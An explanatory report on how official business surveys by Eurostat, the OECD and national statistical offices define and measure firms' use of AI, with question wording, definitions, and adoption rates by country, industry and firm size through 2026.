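# How OECD and Eurostat business surveys measure firms' use of AI

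## How did questions about AI enter official surveys of firms?

An ICT usage survey is an official sample survey in which a national statistical office asks firms which information and communication technologies (ICT) they use. The questions cover topics such as internet connections, websites, online sales, cloud computing and robots, and since the late 2010s they have included artificial intelligence (AI). The main result is an adoption rate, the estimated percentage of firms that use a given technology. Consultancies also publish adoption rates, but *AI Measurement in ICT Usage Surveys* (Ek and Montagnier, 2021) points out that they typically do not pick firms at random and that their response rates are often low or unknown. Statistical offices draw random samples from a known population of firms, so their results can represent that population.

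Two international bodies try to make the national results comparable. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, writes a model questionnaire every year, which member states' statistical offices use to run the survey. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, has its own template, the OECD Model Survey, which countries may use as is or adapt.

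The template for these surveys predates any official question about AI. In the late 1990s, statistical offices in the Nordic countries worked on common questions about firms' use of computers and the internet. The Voorburg Group, an international body of statisticians who specialise in services, helped turn them into a questionnaire, and an OECD working party on indicators for the information society completed the first model version between about 1999 and 2001. Eurostat's annual data begin in 2002.

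### How the Eurostat survey works

The Eurostat survey covers enterprises with at least 10 persons employed, counting both employees and self-employed people. An enterprise is a whole firm, which may have several sites, called establishments. Countries can choose to include smaller firms. In 2025, national statistical offices surveyed 157,000 of the EU's roughly 1.53 million enterprises of this size, or about one in ten (Eurostat 2025). They generally draw the sample from the national business register, choosing firms at random within groups of similar size and industry.

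The survey covers manufacturing, energy and water supply, construction, trade, transport, hotels and restaurants, information and communication, real estate, professional and technical services, administrative services, and computer repair. It excludes farming, mining, public administration, education and health care. Countries could include finance between 2011 and 2013, but Eurostat has left it out since 2014. This leaves a gap in measuring AI use, since nearly one in five Canadian finance and insurance firms already used AI in 2017.

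In Eurostat's model questionnaire, the *Community Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2020*, one person answers for the whole enterprise. The respondent should be a decision maker with major responsibility for ICT, such as the ICT manager or a senior member of the ICT department. In a smaller firm it should be the managing director or the owner, and never someone who deals only with accounts. Eurostat recommends conducting the survey in the first quarter of the year. Respondents describe the firm's situation at the time of the survey unless a question names another period.

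National offices generally weight the results by number of enterprises, so each firm in the population counts equally, whether it has 12 workers or 12,000. The overall adoption rate therefore mostly reflects small enterprises (10 to 49 persons employed), which make up about 83% of the population. Medium enterprises (50 to 249) make up about 14% and large ones (250 or more) about 3%. If every large enterprise in the EU used AI and no other enterprise did, the published rate would be about 3%.

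The office also adjusts the weights for firms that do not reply. If it samples 100 firms from a group of 1,000 similar ones, each would normally represent 10. If only 60 reply, the office raises the weight of each reply to 1,000/60, or about 16.7. This method assumes that the firms that did not reply resemble those that did. Under the instructions, the office may not use other firms' answers to fill in a yes-or-no question that a firm skips or answers with "do not know".

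The questionnaire has limited space, so adding questions about a new subject such as AI leaves less room for established ones. In 2010, 19 countries asked firms how long the questionnaire took them, and the average was 40 minutes. To limit the burden on firms, Eurostat asks some questions only every second or third year.

### The first national questions, 2017 to 2019

Several national statistical offices began asking firms about AI on their own, before Eurostat or the OECD did. Ek and Montagnier later collected these offices' questionnaires, and the table gives the earliest version for each of seven countries.

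| Country | Survey | Year of use | Form of the first AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Survey of Innovation and Business Strategy | 2017 | Yes or no, in a list of emerging technologies |
| Japan | Communication Usage Trend Survey | 2017 | A grid covering AI and the Internet of Things together |
| Korea | Survey on the Information Society | 2017 | A section on use, purposes and reasons for not using AI |
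| United States | Annual Business Survey | 2017 | Extent of use of machine learning and other named technologies |
| France | ICT usage survey | 2018 | Yes or no for each of three origins of the software or equipment |
| Denmark | ICT usage survey | 2019 | Yes or no, followed by sources and types of data |
| Israel | ICT usage survey | 2019 | Yes or no, followed by fields of use, purposes and recruitment |

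Canada first asked firms about AI in a survey about innovation, where it was a single tick box alongside nanotechnology, biotechnology and blockchain. Two years later, Statistics Canada included a block of AI questions in the Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, asking which AI technologies a business used, for what reasons and, if it used none, why not. The United States Census Bureau's first technology questions covered component technologies such as machine learning (software that improves at a task by training on data), each with a definition, but did not use the term "artificial intelligence". In the next round, the Bureau used the term, separated testing from use, and asked firms why they had adopted AI and whether it had changed the number and skills of their workers.

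Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked firms whether they had introduced AI, were considering it or had no intention of doing so. It asked the same about the Internet of Things, the network of connected sensors and devices, and respondents answered both questions by circling one of nine numbers in a grid. The survey went only to firms with at least 100 employees. The Korean survey had a lower threshold of 10 employees, but its unit was the establishment rather than the firm.

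The French statistical office, INSEE, focused its question on where the technology came from. It asked separately about software or equipment that a firm's own staff had developed, that a contractor had made for the firm, or that the firm had bought off the shelf. Firms that answered yes to any of these went on to the questions about purpose. Statistics Denmark focused more on data, asking whether the firm's AI used data from its own systems, public data or the internet, and whether the data were numbers, text, images or sound. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics asked whether firms had tried to recruit AI specialists and had trouble finding them.

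Most of these offices put a short definition of AI above the questions, and each wrote its own. By 2019, a handful of countries had official figures on AI use, but the figures came from different kinds of survey with different questions.

### Eurostat's embedded approach and the module of 2021

Eurostat first asked firms about AI in the *Community Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2020*, though none of the questions contained the words "artificial intelligence". Two questions in the module on big data analysis covered AI methods, one on machine learning and the other on language processing, meaning software that interprets speech or produces natural language. A question about chatbots appeared among those on websites. A separate module covered robots and defined service robots partly by their degree of autonomy.

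Eurostat used an "embedded approach", which placed questions about AI with those about other technologies. Ek and Montagnier report two reasons for this. Eurostat thought the definitions of AI under discussion were too complicated to put to respondents, and it considered AI to be part of other technologies rather than a technology on its own.

The second reason fairly describes how firms acquire much of their AI, but acting on it limited what the questionnaire could measure. Only firms that said they had analysed big data themselves, rather than through an outside provider, were asked about machine learning and language processing. A law firm that used speech recognition for dictation but had no big data could not report it. The reference periods also differed, with the big data questions covering all of 2019 and the chatbot question covering the time of the survey. Eurostat could learn how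 many firms had a chatbot, or how many big data users applied machine learning, but it could not get a sound estimate of how many firms used AI.

Eurostat introduced a separate AI module for 2021. It opened with a short definition and listed seven technologies, and a firm that ticked at least one counted as an AI user. Eurostat put the question to every sampled enterprise with internet access, whether or not it analysed big data.

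There is little recorded explanation for the change. Ek and Montagnier write that several statistical offices had already decided to add an AI module to their ICT usage surveys and that Eurostat would do the same. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Official Statistics*, an issues note for a G20 workshop in February 2021, gives the same account, nearly word for word. Disappointing results from the embedded questions cannot have prompted the switch, because Eurostat had a final version of the 2021 questionnaire by mid-April 2020, before complete results were available. National offices send in their results in the fourth quarter of the survey year.

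The new module did not resolve the original objections. AI was still built into other products, and Eurostat now had to supply a definition. But the list of technologies let respondents look for familiar items, such as speech recognition or image recognition, instead of applying an abstract definition to their firm's software.

### Obligation in the EU, recommendation at the OECD

The Eurostat questionnaire is based on EU law. Regulation (EU) 2019/2152, on European business statistics, sets the general framework, and each year the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts an implementing regulation that lists the data member states must deliver. The regulation for 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025), contains 72 mandatory variables. Eight of them each cover one AI technology, one more than in 2021, and several others concern how firms obtained their AI,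 for example whether their own employees developed it. Member states must also send Eurostat a report on the quality of their data, due for that year by 5 November 2026.

The subject matter can change with each yearly act. In the 2021 questionnaire, the question on the purposes for which firms used AI was compulsory, and the question on how they had acquired it was optional. For 2026, the Commission has made the question on acquisition compulsory and the one on purposes optional. Questions on firms' reasons for not using AI and on whether they check AI results for bias against individuals are also optional. The core list of technologies remains mandatory because the Digital Decade Policy Programme, which sets the EU's digital targets for 2030, requires figures on firms' take-up of AI.

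These regulations bind governments, and a firm's duty to respond comes from national law. In Luxembourg, for example, the statistical institute STATEC cites both the EU regulation and a 2011 national law on the first page of its *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), and tells businesses that the national law obliges them to respond. The EU rules also do not prescribe the exact wording of each question. The wording comes from the model questionnaire, which countries translate and occasionally alter slightly.

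The OECD has no comparable control over its members' questionnaires. It worked on AI questions through its Working Party on Measurement and Analysis of the Digital Economy (MADE), the successor to the group that had completed the first Model Survey. Irene Ek, of the Swedish Agency for Growth Policy Analysis, and Pierre Montagnier, of the OECD, wrote their review of AI questions in business surveys as a MADE document. The OECD's committee on digital policy approved it in November 2020, and the OECD published it in March 2021. Ek and Montagnier compared the definitions of AI in seven countries' surveys with those of Eurostat and the OECD. They then compared the surveys' questions and first results, and judged that the results were not yet comparable between countries.

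Ek and Montagnier's main finding about definitions was that no official statistical definition of AI existed. The OECD had adopted a definition of an "AI system" in May 2019 as part of its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, but the Recommendation sets out principles for governments and for organisations that develop or use AI, and its definition was not designed for managers filling in a survey. Ek and Montagnier proposed a measurement agenda with agreed definitions and methods, and a repository of statistically rigorous questions that countries could draw on. They suggested that MADE might pursue both lines of work in 2021 and 2022. The G20 note included a question for delegates on whether they could agree on a common operational definition for business surveys.

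A new edition of the Model Survey would have been the natural place for such an agreement, but the OECD appears never to have published one that includes AI. The description of the OECD's business database, *ICT Access And Usage By Businesses*, which has data up to 2024, still cites the second revision of the Model Survey as its basis. However, Benoit (2025), in *OECD Work on Measuring E-commerce and the Digital Economy*, lists AI as a current focus of the working party that now handles these statistics.

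The OECD has mostly harmonised figures after countries have collected them. According to its *Statistical Annex* (2024), it takes the indicators as Eurostat publishes them for the 26 OECD members that belong to the European statistical system, and for Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania. It collects the remaining data from national offices, which for the business indicators are those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Japan, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Breakdowns such as size class follow Eurostat's unless otherwise noted for a country.

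The EU module has become the nearest thing to an international standard for AI questions, because the OECD gets most countries' data from Eurostat and fits the rest into Eurostat's categories where possible. The module has no legal force outside Europe, so a statistical office in Canada or Japan can keep its own wording, reference period and minimum firm size. The OECD records these differences in a methodological file for each country.

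## What do the surveys ask, and what do they count as AI?

Most official figures on firms' use of AI depend on the wording of one block of questions, which Eurostat wrote for the *Community Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2021* (2021). The block fills about two pages and has 28 yes-or-no items.

### The Eurostat module of 2021

The module opens by defining AI as systems that use technologies such as text mining, computer vision or machine learning to gather or use data and, with varying levels of autonomy, predict, recommend or decide on the best action for achieving specific goals. Eurostat adds that AI can be pure software or part of a device. Its software examples are chatbots and business virtual assistants, face recognition, machine translation, and data analysis based on machine learning. Its device examples are autonomous robots for warehouses or assembly work, and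 drones that monitor production or handle parcels.

Eurostat then asks a yes-or-no question about whether the enterprise uses each of seven technologies. The examples below come from the Agency for Statistics of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Usage of Information and Communication Technologies in Enterprises, 2024* (2024), a set of explanatory notes for a survey that follows Eurostat's guidelines.

- **Text mining:** analysis of written language, for example to track what people write about a firm on social media.
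- **Speech recognition:** conversion of speech into a form that a computer can process, for example to manage calls to a call centre.
- **Language generation:** production of written or spoken language, for example product descriptions for an online shop.
- **Image recognition:** identification of objects or people in images, for example to find defective products.
- **Machine learning for data analysis:** for example, to adjust prices to current demand.
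- **AI-based process automation:** software that automates workflows or assists in decisions, for example by imitating what a clerk does on screen.
- **Autonomous machines:** robots, vehicles or drones that move according to what they observe around them.

One "yes" makes a firm an AI user, so a shop with a single speech recognition licence counts the same as a carmaker with a thousand autonomous robots. If an enterprise consists of several legal units, a "yes" from one of them counts for the whole enterprise. The Bosnian notes also limit the question to AI that the firm uses, so a software company that develops AI only to sell it should answer "no".

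The seven technologies overlap. A customer service chatbot analyses text, generates replies and may rely on machine learning, so a firm that uses one could reasonably tick one, two or three boxes. This doesn't affect the overall adoption rate, but it makes the figures for individual technologies less precise. The list also has no box for other kinds of AI, whereas Statistics Canada's 2019 list ended with "other", "none" and "don't know".

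Firms that tick at least one technology then report what they use AI for. The 2021 options were marketing or sales, production, business administration, management, logistics, ICT security, and human resources. Each option comes with examples, such as route planning for logistics or screening job applicants for human resources. The options do not cover every possible use, so a firm that uses AI can answer "no" to all seven.

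The next question is how the firm acquired its AI. Its own employees may have developed the software, or modified a commercial or open-source product. The firm may also have hired an outside provider or bought a ready-to-use commercial system. Eurostat specifies that the ready-to-use option includes AI already built into something the firm bought, which is the clearest sign in the module that AI inside another product counts.

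The survey asks firms that tick no AI technology whether they have ever considered using one. Only firms that have considered it see the list of eight possible reasons for not using AI: high costs, lack of expertise, incompatibility with existing systems, problems with data, privacy concerns, unclear legal consequences, ethical considerations, and a lack of usefulness to the firm. A bakery that has never thought about AI skips the list, although "not useful" might well be its reason. The results therefore cover only the obstacles for firms that have considered AI, which are a minority of non-users in some industries and may be a majority in others.

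### Definitions in other surveys

Eurostat's definition is close to the one in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Its output influences a real or virtual environment, and its autonomy can vary. Eurostat left out the reference to an environment and added technologies and examples. The table compares both definitions with the seven national ones that Ek and Montagnier collected.

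| Definition | What the system does | Autonomy | Goals | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Predicts, recommends or decides | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eurostat, 2021 | Predicts, recommends or decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, 2019 | Displays "intelligent behaviour" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sweden, 2020 | Displays "intelligent behaviour" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark, 2019 | "Thinks", analyses, solves problems and connects patterns | No | No | Yes |
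| France, 2019 | Performs cognitive tasks that people traditionally did | No | No | Yes |
| Israel, 2019 | Functions appropriately and with foresight | No | No | No |
| Japan, 2017 | Learns, infers, recognises or judges through data analysis | No | No | No |
| Korea, 2018 | Reasons, perceives and understands language | No | No | Yes |

Autonomy and goals exclude very little as tests of what counts as AI. The definitions that mention autonomy refer to "varying levels" or "some degree" of it and set no minimum. A thermostat, for example, has a goal and acts on its own. A Canadian or Swedish respondent could exclude it only by deciding that its behaviour is not intelligent, and neither definition explains what "intelligent" means.

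Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics defined "intelligence" as the quality that lets an entity function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. A manager would find this hard to apply to an invoicing program. The French definition is easier to apply but very broad. Read literally, it includes ordinary payroll software, since calculating wages used to be a clerk's job. INSEE's examples, such as voice and image recognition, suggest a narrower meaning, though they also include "decision support".

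The examples a survey gives can also change which firms count as AI users. The Korean definition gives voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Bixby as examples of AI, while Statistics Canada told firms to leave out personal virtual assistants. A firm whose only AI was Siri would have counted as a user in Korea but not in Canada.

### Sweden's test of its definition

Statistics Sweden put its definition of AI through cognitive testing, trying out draft questions on 15 firms of different sizes, regions and industries and 5 public sector organisations to learn how they understood them. Most understood the definition with only minor problems. ICT firms and some public bodies, for instance in medicine, already knew what AI was.

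People who knew little about AI had trouble recognising it as part of a larger system, so Statistics Sweden gave them examples, including fraud detection, machine translation and self-driving vehicles. After the test, it added security systems and diagnostics to the list and named related technologies such as machine learning and computer vision.

Respondents who did not work directly with ICT tended to focus on the examples and pay less attention to the definition. A firm that used AI to forecast electricity demand, for instance, might answer "no" because the examples did not include forecasting. The office concluded that it had to balance the definition and the examples so that respondents would not mistake the examples for a list of requirements.

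Twenty interviews can reveal a misunderstanding but not how common it is among firms. The finding still matters for the Eurostat module because respondents often skip introductory texts, as Ek and Montagnier note. Those respondents can judge what counts as AI only from the seven technologies listed in the question.

Statistics Sweden also used the test to decide what counts as "use". It wanted to measure intentional use, so it told firms to disregard standard software such as search engines, personal virtual assistants and smartphone apps. Otherwise, almost any firm with an internet connection could report using AI, whether or not it had chosen to adopt it. It included experimental use because many applications were still in development.

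The EU made a similar choice in its separate survey of households. *Measuring How People Use AI* (Attwenger, 2024) explains that the survey covers only generative AI, meaning tools that create content such as text or images, because people use these tools consciously. The survey may therefore miss AI-powered search and other built-in features. Eurostat's 2021 module for enterprises does not exclude such features. It counts "business virtual assistants" as AI and lets respondents judge whether search engines qualify.

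### What had changed by 2025 and 2026

Recent questionnaires from Ireland and Norway show how Eurostat's module has developed. Norway is outside the EU, but its questionnaire follows Eurostat's model so closely that the English version still contains Eurostat's reminders to "add national examples". The table compares the 2021 list with the lists in the Irish Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2025* (2025) and Statistics Norway's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2025* (2025).

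| Technology | Eurostat, 2021 | Ireland and Norway, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of written language | Text mining | Text mining in Norway, "data mining" in Ireland |
| Speech recognition | Speech to machine-readable format | Same |
| Language generation | Written or spoken language | Programming code added |
| Generation of pictures, video and sound | Not on the list | New item |
| Image recognition | Objects or persons in images | Norway adds videos |
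| Machine learning | For data analysis | Same |
| Process automation | AI-based robotic process automation | Same, but now only as an example |
| Autonomous machines | Robots, vehicles and drones | Same |

In 2021 the items began with "technologies". Almost all now begin with "AI technologies", which reminds respondents that ordinary software does not qualify. The Irish example of data mining instead widens what respondents might count, because the term covers the search for patterns in any data, written or not. Irish respondents select all the technologies that apply or "none of the above", while Norwegian respondents answer yes or no to each.

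The definition also changed. It now describes AI systems as systems that "gather, use and/or produce data", for example to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and no longer mentions goals or the best action. The examples now include generative AI but not machine translation. The Bosnian questionnaire for 2024 still had the old definition and seven technologies, which suggests that Eurostat made these changes for 2025.

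The OECD has updated its own definition in a similar way. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, quotes the new text in a document on household surveys. The text adds "content" to the outputs of an AI system. It also describes how a system infers outputs from its input and how systems differ in their ability to adapt after deployment. The Irish and Norwegian questionnaires mention neither inference nor adaptation.

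No single item covers generative AI. A firm that uses it for text or code ticks language generation, and one that uses it for pictures, video or sound ticks the new item. But language generation also includes older technology, such as the synthetic voice in a telephone menu. Counting the firms that tick either box therefore gives only an approximate figure for generative AI use.

The Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) and Statistics Norway's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) list the same eight technologies. Neither questionnaire mentions AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A firm that uses one can still report it under process automation, or under language generation if the agent writes code, and would then count as an AI user, but the published results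 cannot show how many firms use agents. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage*, a set of slides from a symposium on ICT statistics, describes statisticians' dilemma between covering new developments and measuring the same thing over time.

Eurostat has changed the other questions more freely. By 2025 it had added two options to the list of purposes for which firms use AI: accounting and finance, and research and development. The list still had seven options, because it had combined business administration, management and human resources into one.

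The question on how firms acquired their AI changed in 2026. Norway had used the 2021 wording through 2025, and Ireland had left the question out. Firms now report whether their own employees or an outside provider developed the AI, or whether they used open-source or closed-source software, "free of charge or for a fee". ChatGPT is listed as an example of closed-source software. A follow-up question asks whether anyone modified the software for the firm. The 2026 version omits the earlier remark about AI that came as part of another purchase.

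Norway also asks firms that use AI whether they use it to process data on individuals, such as facial images or purchase records. If they do, it asks whether they check the results for bias based on characteristics such as sex, age or ethnic origin. Ireland asks neither question, and it does not ask non-users why they don't use AI.

Both countries added generative AI to their lists of paid cloud services in 2026 and told firms to disregard AI features in other software for that item. The AI module has no such instruction. A firm whose word processor drafts letters could therefore report language generation in the AI module and correctly leave the cloud item blank.

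### Four invented firms

Four made-up cases show how the 2021 wording works. The Bosnian notes help with some of these cases because they explain nearly the same questions, but a firm filling in the form may not have seen the notes.

A furniture exporter that buys translation software should count as an AI user, because the definition of AI mentions machine translation. But translation is not one of the seven technologies firms can tick, so the respondent has to work out that the software analyses written language, generates it, or both. Machine translation appears again as an example under business administration, but only firms that have already ticked a technology reach that question. The 2025 questionnaires in Ireland and Norway do not mention translation anywhere in the AI module.

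If a wholesaler's software copies orders into its stock system according to fixed rules, it should not count as AI. Eurostat limits process automation to AI-based software, and the Bosnian notes explicitly exclude automation that only follows rules. But the survey item begins with "technologies automating different workflows", which describes the wholesaler's software, so a respondent who overlooks the qualification in brackets would tick it.

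**Architects at a small practice use a chatbot for their reports, without the owner's approval.** A chatbot is clearly AI, but Eurostat asks whether the *enterprise* uses it and does not explain whether unofficial use by employees counts. The lack of a licence does not rule it out, because the Bosnian notes say a firm can use something it does not own. The 2026 wording accepts free software, but the question is still how the enterprise acquired it, so the status of unofficial use remains unclear. In practice, the answer depends on whether the owner knows about the chatbot and considers it part of the business.

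Suppose a plumbing company's accounting software uses machine learning to sort invoices, and nobody at the company knows. By the wording, this should count as using AI, because the software analyses data with machine learning and the 2021 question on acquisition includes AI that came inside a purchased system. The Bosnian notes give automatic suggestions for accounting codes as an example. But the owner can only report what he is aware of, and would probably answer "no" unless the vendor advertised the feature. If the company instead left its books entirely to an outside accountant with the same software, "no" would be correct under the Bosnian notes, which exclude technology that only a service provider uses. The same company could have answered "yes" to Statistics Denmark's 2019 question, which explicitly included services from external suppliers.

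## How many firms use AI, by country and firm size?

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) gives the latest EU-wide adoption rate, which is 20% for 2025. Eurostat first published that figure in December 2025, so it will probably publish a rate for 2026 soon. Several national statistical offices have already released results for 2026, which show another year of fast growth.

### National results for 2026

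In Finland, 55% of enterprises used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Germany's rate rose from 26% to 37%, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistical office. The German rate is now about the same as Finland's was a year earlier.

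INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026) reports that 33.6% of Spanish firms used AI in the first quarter of 2026. In Latvia, the share was 18.5%, up 6.3 percentage points from 2025, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

The shares of firms using AI in Finland, Germany and Latvia started from very different levels but grew by similar proportions, between 42% and 52%. If the EU share grew at the same pace, it would be about 28% to 30% in 2026. This is a rough guess, since these three countries may not represent the other 24.

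### The EU rate since 2021

Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports Eurostat's figures for the share of firms using AI: 7.65% in 2021, 8.06% in 2023, 13.48% in 2024 and 19.95% in 2025. The share rose by only 0.4 points between 2021 and 2023, then by 5.4 points in 2024 and 6.5 points in 2025.

The timing of this growth fits the spread of generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months before firms answered the 2023 questionnaire, so the 2024 survey was the first to follow a full year of its use. But the surveys don't ask firms why they started using AI, so they can't show how much of the growth came from generative AI.

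There is no EU rate for 2022, probably because Eurostat did not yet ask about AI every year.

Sources give the 2023 rate as either 8.0% or 8.1%. The 8.0% figure comes from Eurostat's first release on the 2024 results, which EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises* reproduces. Eurostat probably revised the 2023 figure slightly after that release, since 8.06% rounds to 8.1% and rounding alone does not explain the difference.

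### Countries in 2025

The table shows the three highest and three lowest rates in the EU in 2025, with a selection of other countries.

| Country | Enterprises using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 42.0% |
| Finland | 37.8% |
| Sweden | 35.0% |
| Germany | 26.0% |
| **EU** | **20.0%** |
| Italy | 16.4% |
| Latvia | 12.2% |
| Cyprus | 9.3% |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% |
| Poland | 8.4% |
| Turkey (not in the EU) | 7.4% |
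| Romania | 5.2% |

The Italian rate comes from *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's results by the telecommunications company Gruppo TIM. The Latvian rate is derived from the increase that the national office reported for 2026. Germany ranked eighth among the member states, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), a research note comparing German firms with firms across the EU.

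The gap between Denmark, which has the highest rate, and Romania, which has the lowest, widened from 24.5 percentage points in 2024 to 36.8 in 2025. Denmark's rate rose by 14.5 points that year. Romania's rate grew faster in proportion, from only 3.1% in 2024, so the Danish rate was about nine times the Romanian rate in 2024 and about eight times in 2025.

AI adoption also speeds up at different times in different countries. Between 2023 and 2024, Sweden's rate rose by 14.7 percentage points, to 25.1%, while Spain's rose by only 2.1 and Portugal's by 0.8. By early 2026, however, a third of Spanish firms were using AI, so a country's position in one year is a poor guide to its position two years later.

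### Industries

AI use varies even more between industries than between most countries. In 2025, about 62.5% of EU enterprises in information and communication, which includes software developers and telecommunications providers, used AI. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an article on the EU's open data portal (data.europa.eu), ranks professional and scientific firms second at 40%, followed by electricity and other utilities at 34%. Rates were generally below 12% in construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants.

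Industries rank in much the same order in Finland, but their rates of AI use are far higher. The longer Finnish version of the 2026 release, Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), gives 96% for publishing and ICT services, 79% for professional, scientific and technical firms and 71% for wholesalers. Transport (36%) and construction (32%) have the lowest rates, but Finnish construction firms were still more likely to use AI in 2026 than the average EU firm was in 2025. In Spain, the 2026 rates were 38.2% in services, 29.1% in industry and 22.6% in construction.

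A country with many software companies will have a higher overall rate than one with many hotels, even if their firms are otherwise alike. This difference in industry mix does not explain Germany's lead over the EU average. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* splits the economy into eight groups of activities, and German firms were ahead in each. The difference was largest in information and communication, where 75.4% of German firms used AI.

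### Small and large firms

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a working paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, covers 2021 to 2025 and finds that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind in every country considered.

Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), a commercial report, cites Eurostat figures showing that 11% of small, 21% of medium and 41% of large enterprises in the EU used AI in 2024. The OECD's rates for that year are similar. The table compares small and large enterprises.

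| Area and year | Small | Large | Gap in points | Large rate divided by small rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 | 11% | 41% | 30 | 3.7 |
| OECD, 2024 | 11.9% | 40% | 28 | 3.4 |
| Germany, 2025 | 23.1% | 57.0% | 34 | 2.5 |
| Germany, 2026 | 33% | 73% | 40 | 2.2 |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 62.9% | 48 | 4.1 |

The German figures for 2026 come from *Befragung zu IT-Technologien* (Knauth, 2026), a news report on the Destatis release. Whether they show small firms catching up depends on how the gap is measured. The gap grew by six percentage points in a year, because the share of firms using AI rose by 16 points among large firms and 10 among small ones. But the ratio of the large firms' share to the small firms' share fell, because the small firms' share grew by 43% and the large firms' by 28%.

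Both measures have a weakness. The ratio has to fall eventually because no rate can exceed 100% and large firms will reach that limit first. The gap in percentage points is narrow when hardly any firms use a technology and when nearly all do, so it tends to widen in between.

Odds, the number of users for every non-user, are less sensitive to these limits. Between 2025 and 2026, the odds rose from 1.3 to 2.7 among large German firms and from 0.30 to 0.49 among small ones. The odds for large firms were 4.4 times those for small firms in 2025 and 5.5 times in 2026. By this measure, small German firms fell further behind, although one year in one country is weak evidence of a trend.

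The Finnish results make it very unlikely that the size gap exists only because large firms are concentrated in industries that use a lot of AI. In 2026, 83% of Finnish firms with at least 100 employees used AI. If size made no difference within an industry, this rate would be an average of the industry rates, weighted by the number of large firms in each. Only publishing and ICT services, at 96%, were above 83%, and professional services came next at 79%. Nearly a quarter of large firms would therefore have to be in publishing and ICT services even if all the others were in professional services, and that share would have to be higher to allow for any large manufacturers, builders or retailers.

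### Why large firms adopt more

In *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026), Eurostat suggests that large firms may use AI more because it is complex to introduce, it costs money, smaller firms often lack the relevant expertise, and large firms benefit from economies of scale. For example, a €50,000 system for sorting customer complaints is more useful to a company with a million customers than to one with a thousand. Eurostat does not measure how much each factor contributes.

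Part of the gap also arises because the survey counts a firm as an AI user if it has a single use of AI, and a large firm has more places where someone might use it. A firm of 400 people might have 20 teams, each with an 11% chance of using AI, the same as a small EU firm in 2024. If the teams decided independently, the chance that at least one used AI would be 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%.

The actual rate for large enterprises was 41%. The calculation overstates the effect because teams in the same firm share managers, software and rules, so their decisions are far from independent. But it shows that large firms could have a much higher adoption rate even if their staff used AI no more than the staff of small firms.

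In a Finnish survey, 27% of all firms reported having written guidelines or procedures for using AI in 2026, up 12 percentage points from a year before. That is about half the share that used AI. Among firms with at least 100 employees, 68% had such documents, compared with 16% of those with 10 to 19. These figures give some idea of how formally firms have adopted AI, but they are an imperfect measure of how much firms use it, because large firms tend to write more things down in general.

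Most of these figures exclude the smallest firms, because the Eurostat survey starts at 10 persons employed. Spain also surveys firms below that size. INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y comercio electrónico en las empresas* reports that 21.4% of those with an internet connection used AI in early 2026. About a fifth of the smallest firms have no connection, so the rate among all firms with fewer than 10 employees is about 17%. Since these firms far outnumber larger ones, a rate for all Spanish businesses would be much closer to 17% than to the published 33.6%.

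### Which technologies firms use

The most widely used technology on the list is software that analyses written language, which 11.8% of EU enterprises used in 2025, up from 6.9% in 2024. Use of AI to generate written or spoken language rose from 5.4% to 8.8%. Generating pictures, video or sound, added to the list in 2025, ranked second at 9.5%, and 7.2% of firms used speech recognition.

These four rates add up to 37.3%, nearly twice the overall rate of 20%, so AI users ticked at least 1.9 of the eight technologies on average. The items overlap, so a firm that ticked two had not necessarily bought two products. According to data.europa.eu, industries with high adoption rates tend to combine several applications, while those with low rates typically rely on one.

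The table compares the two leading AI technologies across the EU and three countries with results for 2026. Destatis reports the share of AI-using firms that use each technology, while the other statistical offices report the share of all firms. The table shows both shares, with one calculated from the other.

| Area and year | Text analysis, all firms | Text analysis, AI users | Pictures, video or sound, all firms | Pictures, video or sound, AI users |
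|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | 11.8% | 59% | 9.5% | 48% |
| Latvia, 2026 | 13.8% | 75% | 11.8% | 64% |
| Germany, 2026 | 20% | 54% | 22% | 59% |
| Finland, 2026 | 44% | 80% | 35% | 64% |

The share of firms using AI is about three times as high in Finland as in Latvia, but AI users in both countries choose these technologies at about the same rate. Germany is the exception, since its firms use AI to produce pictures, video or sound more often than to analyse text.

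### Purposes and reasons for not using AI

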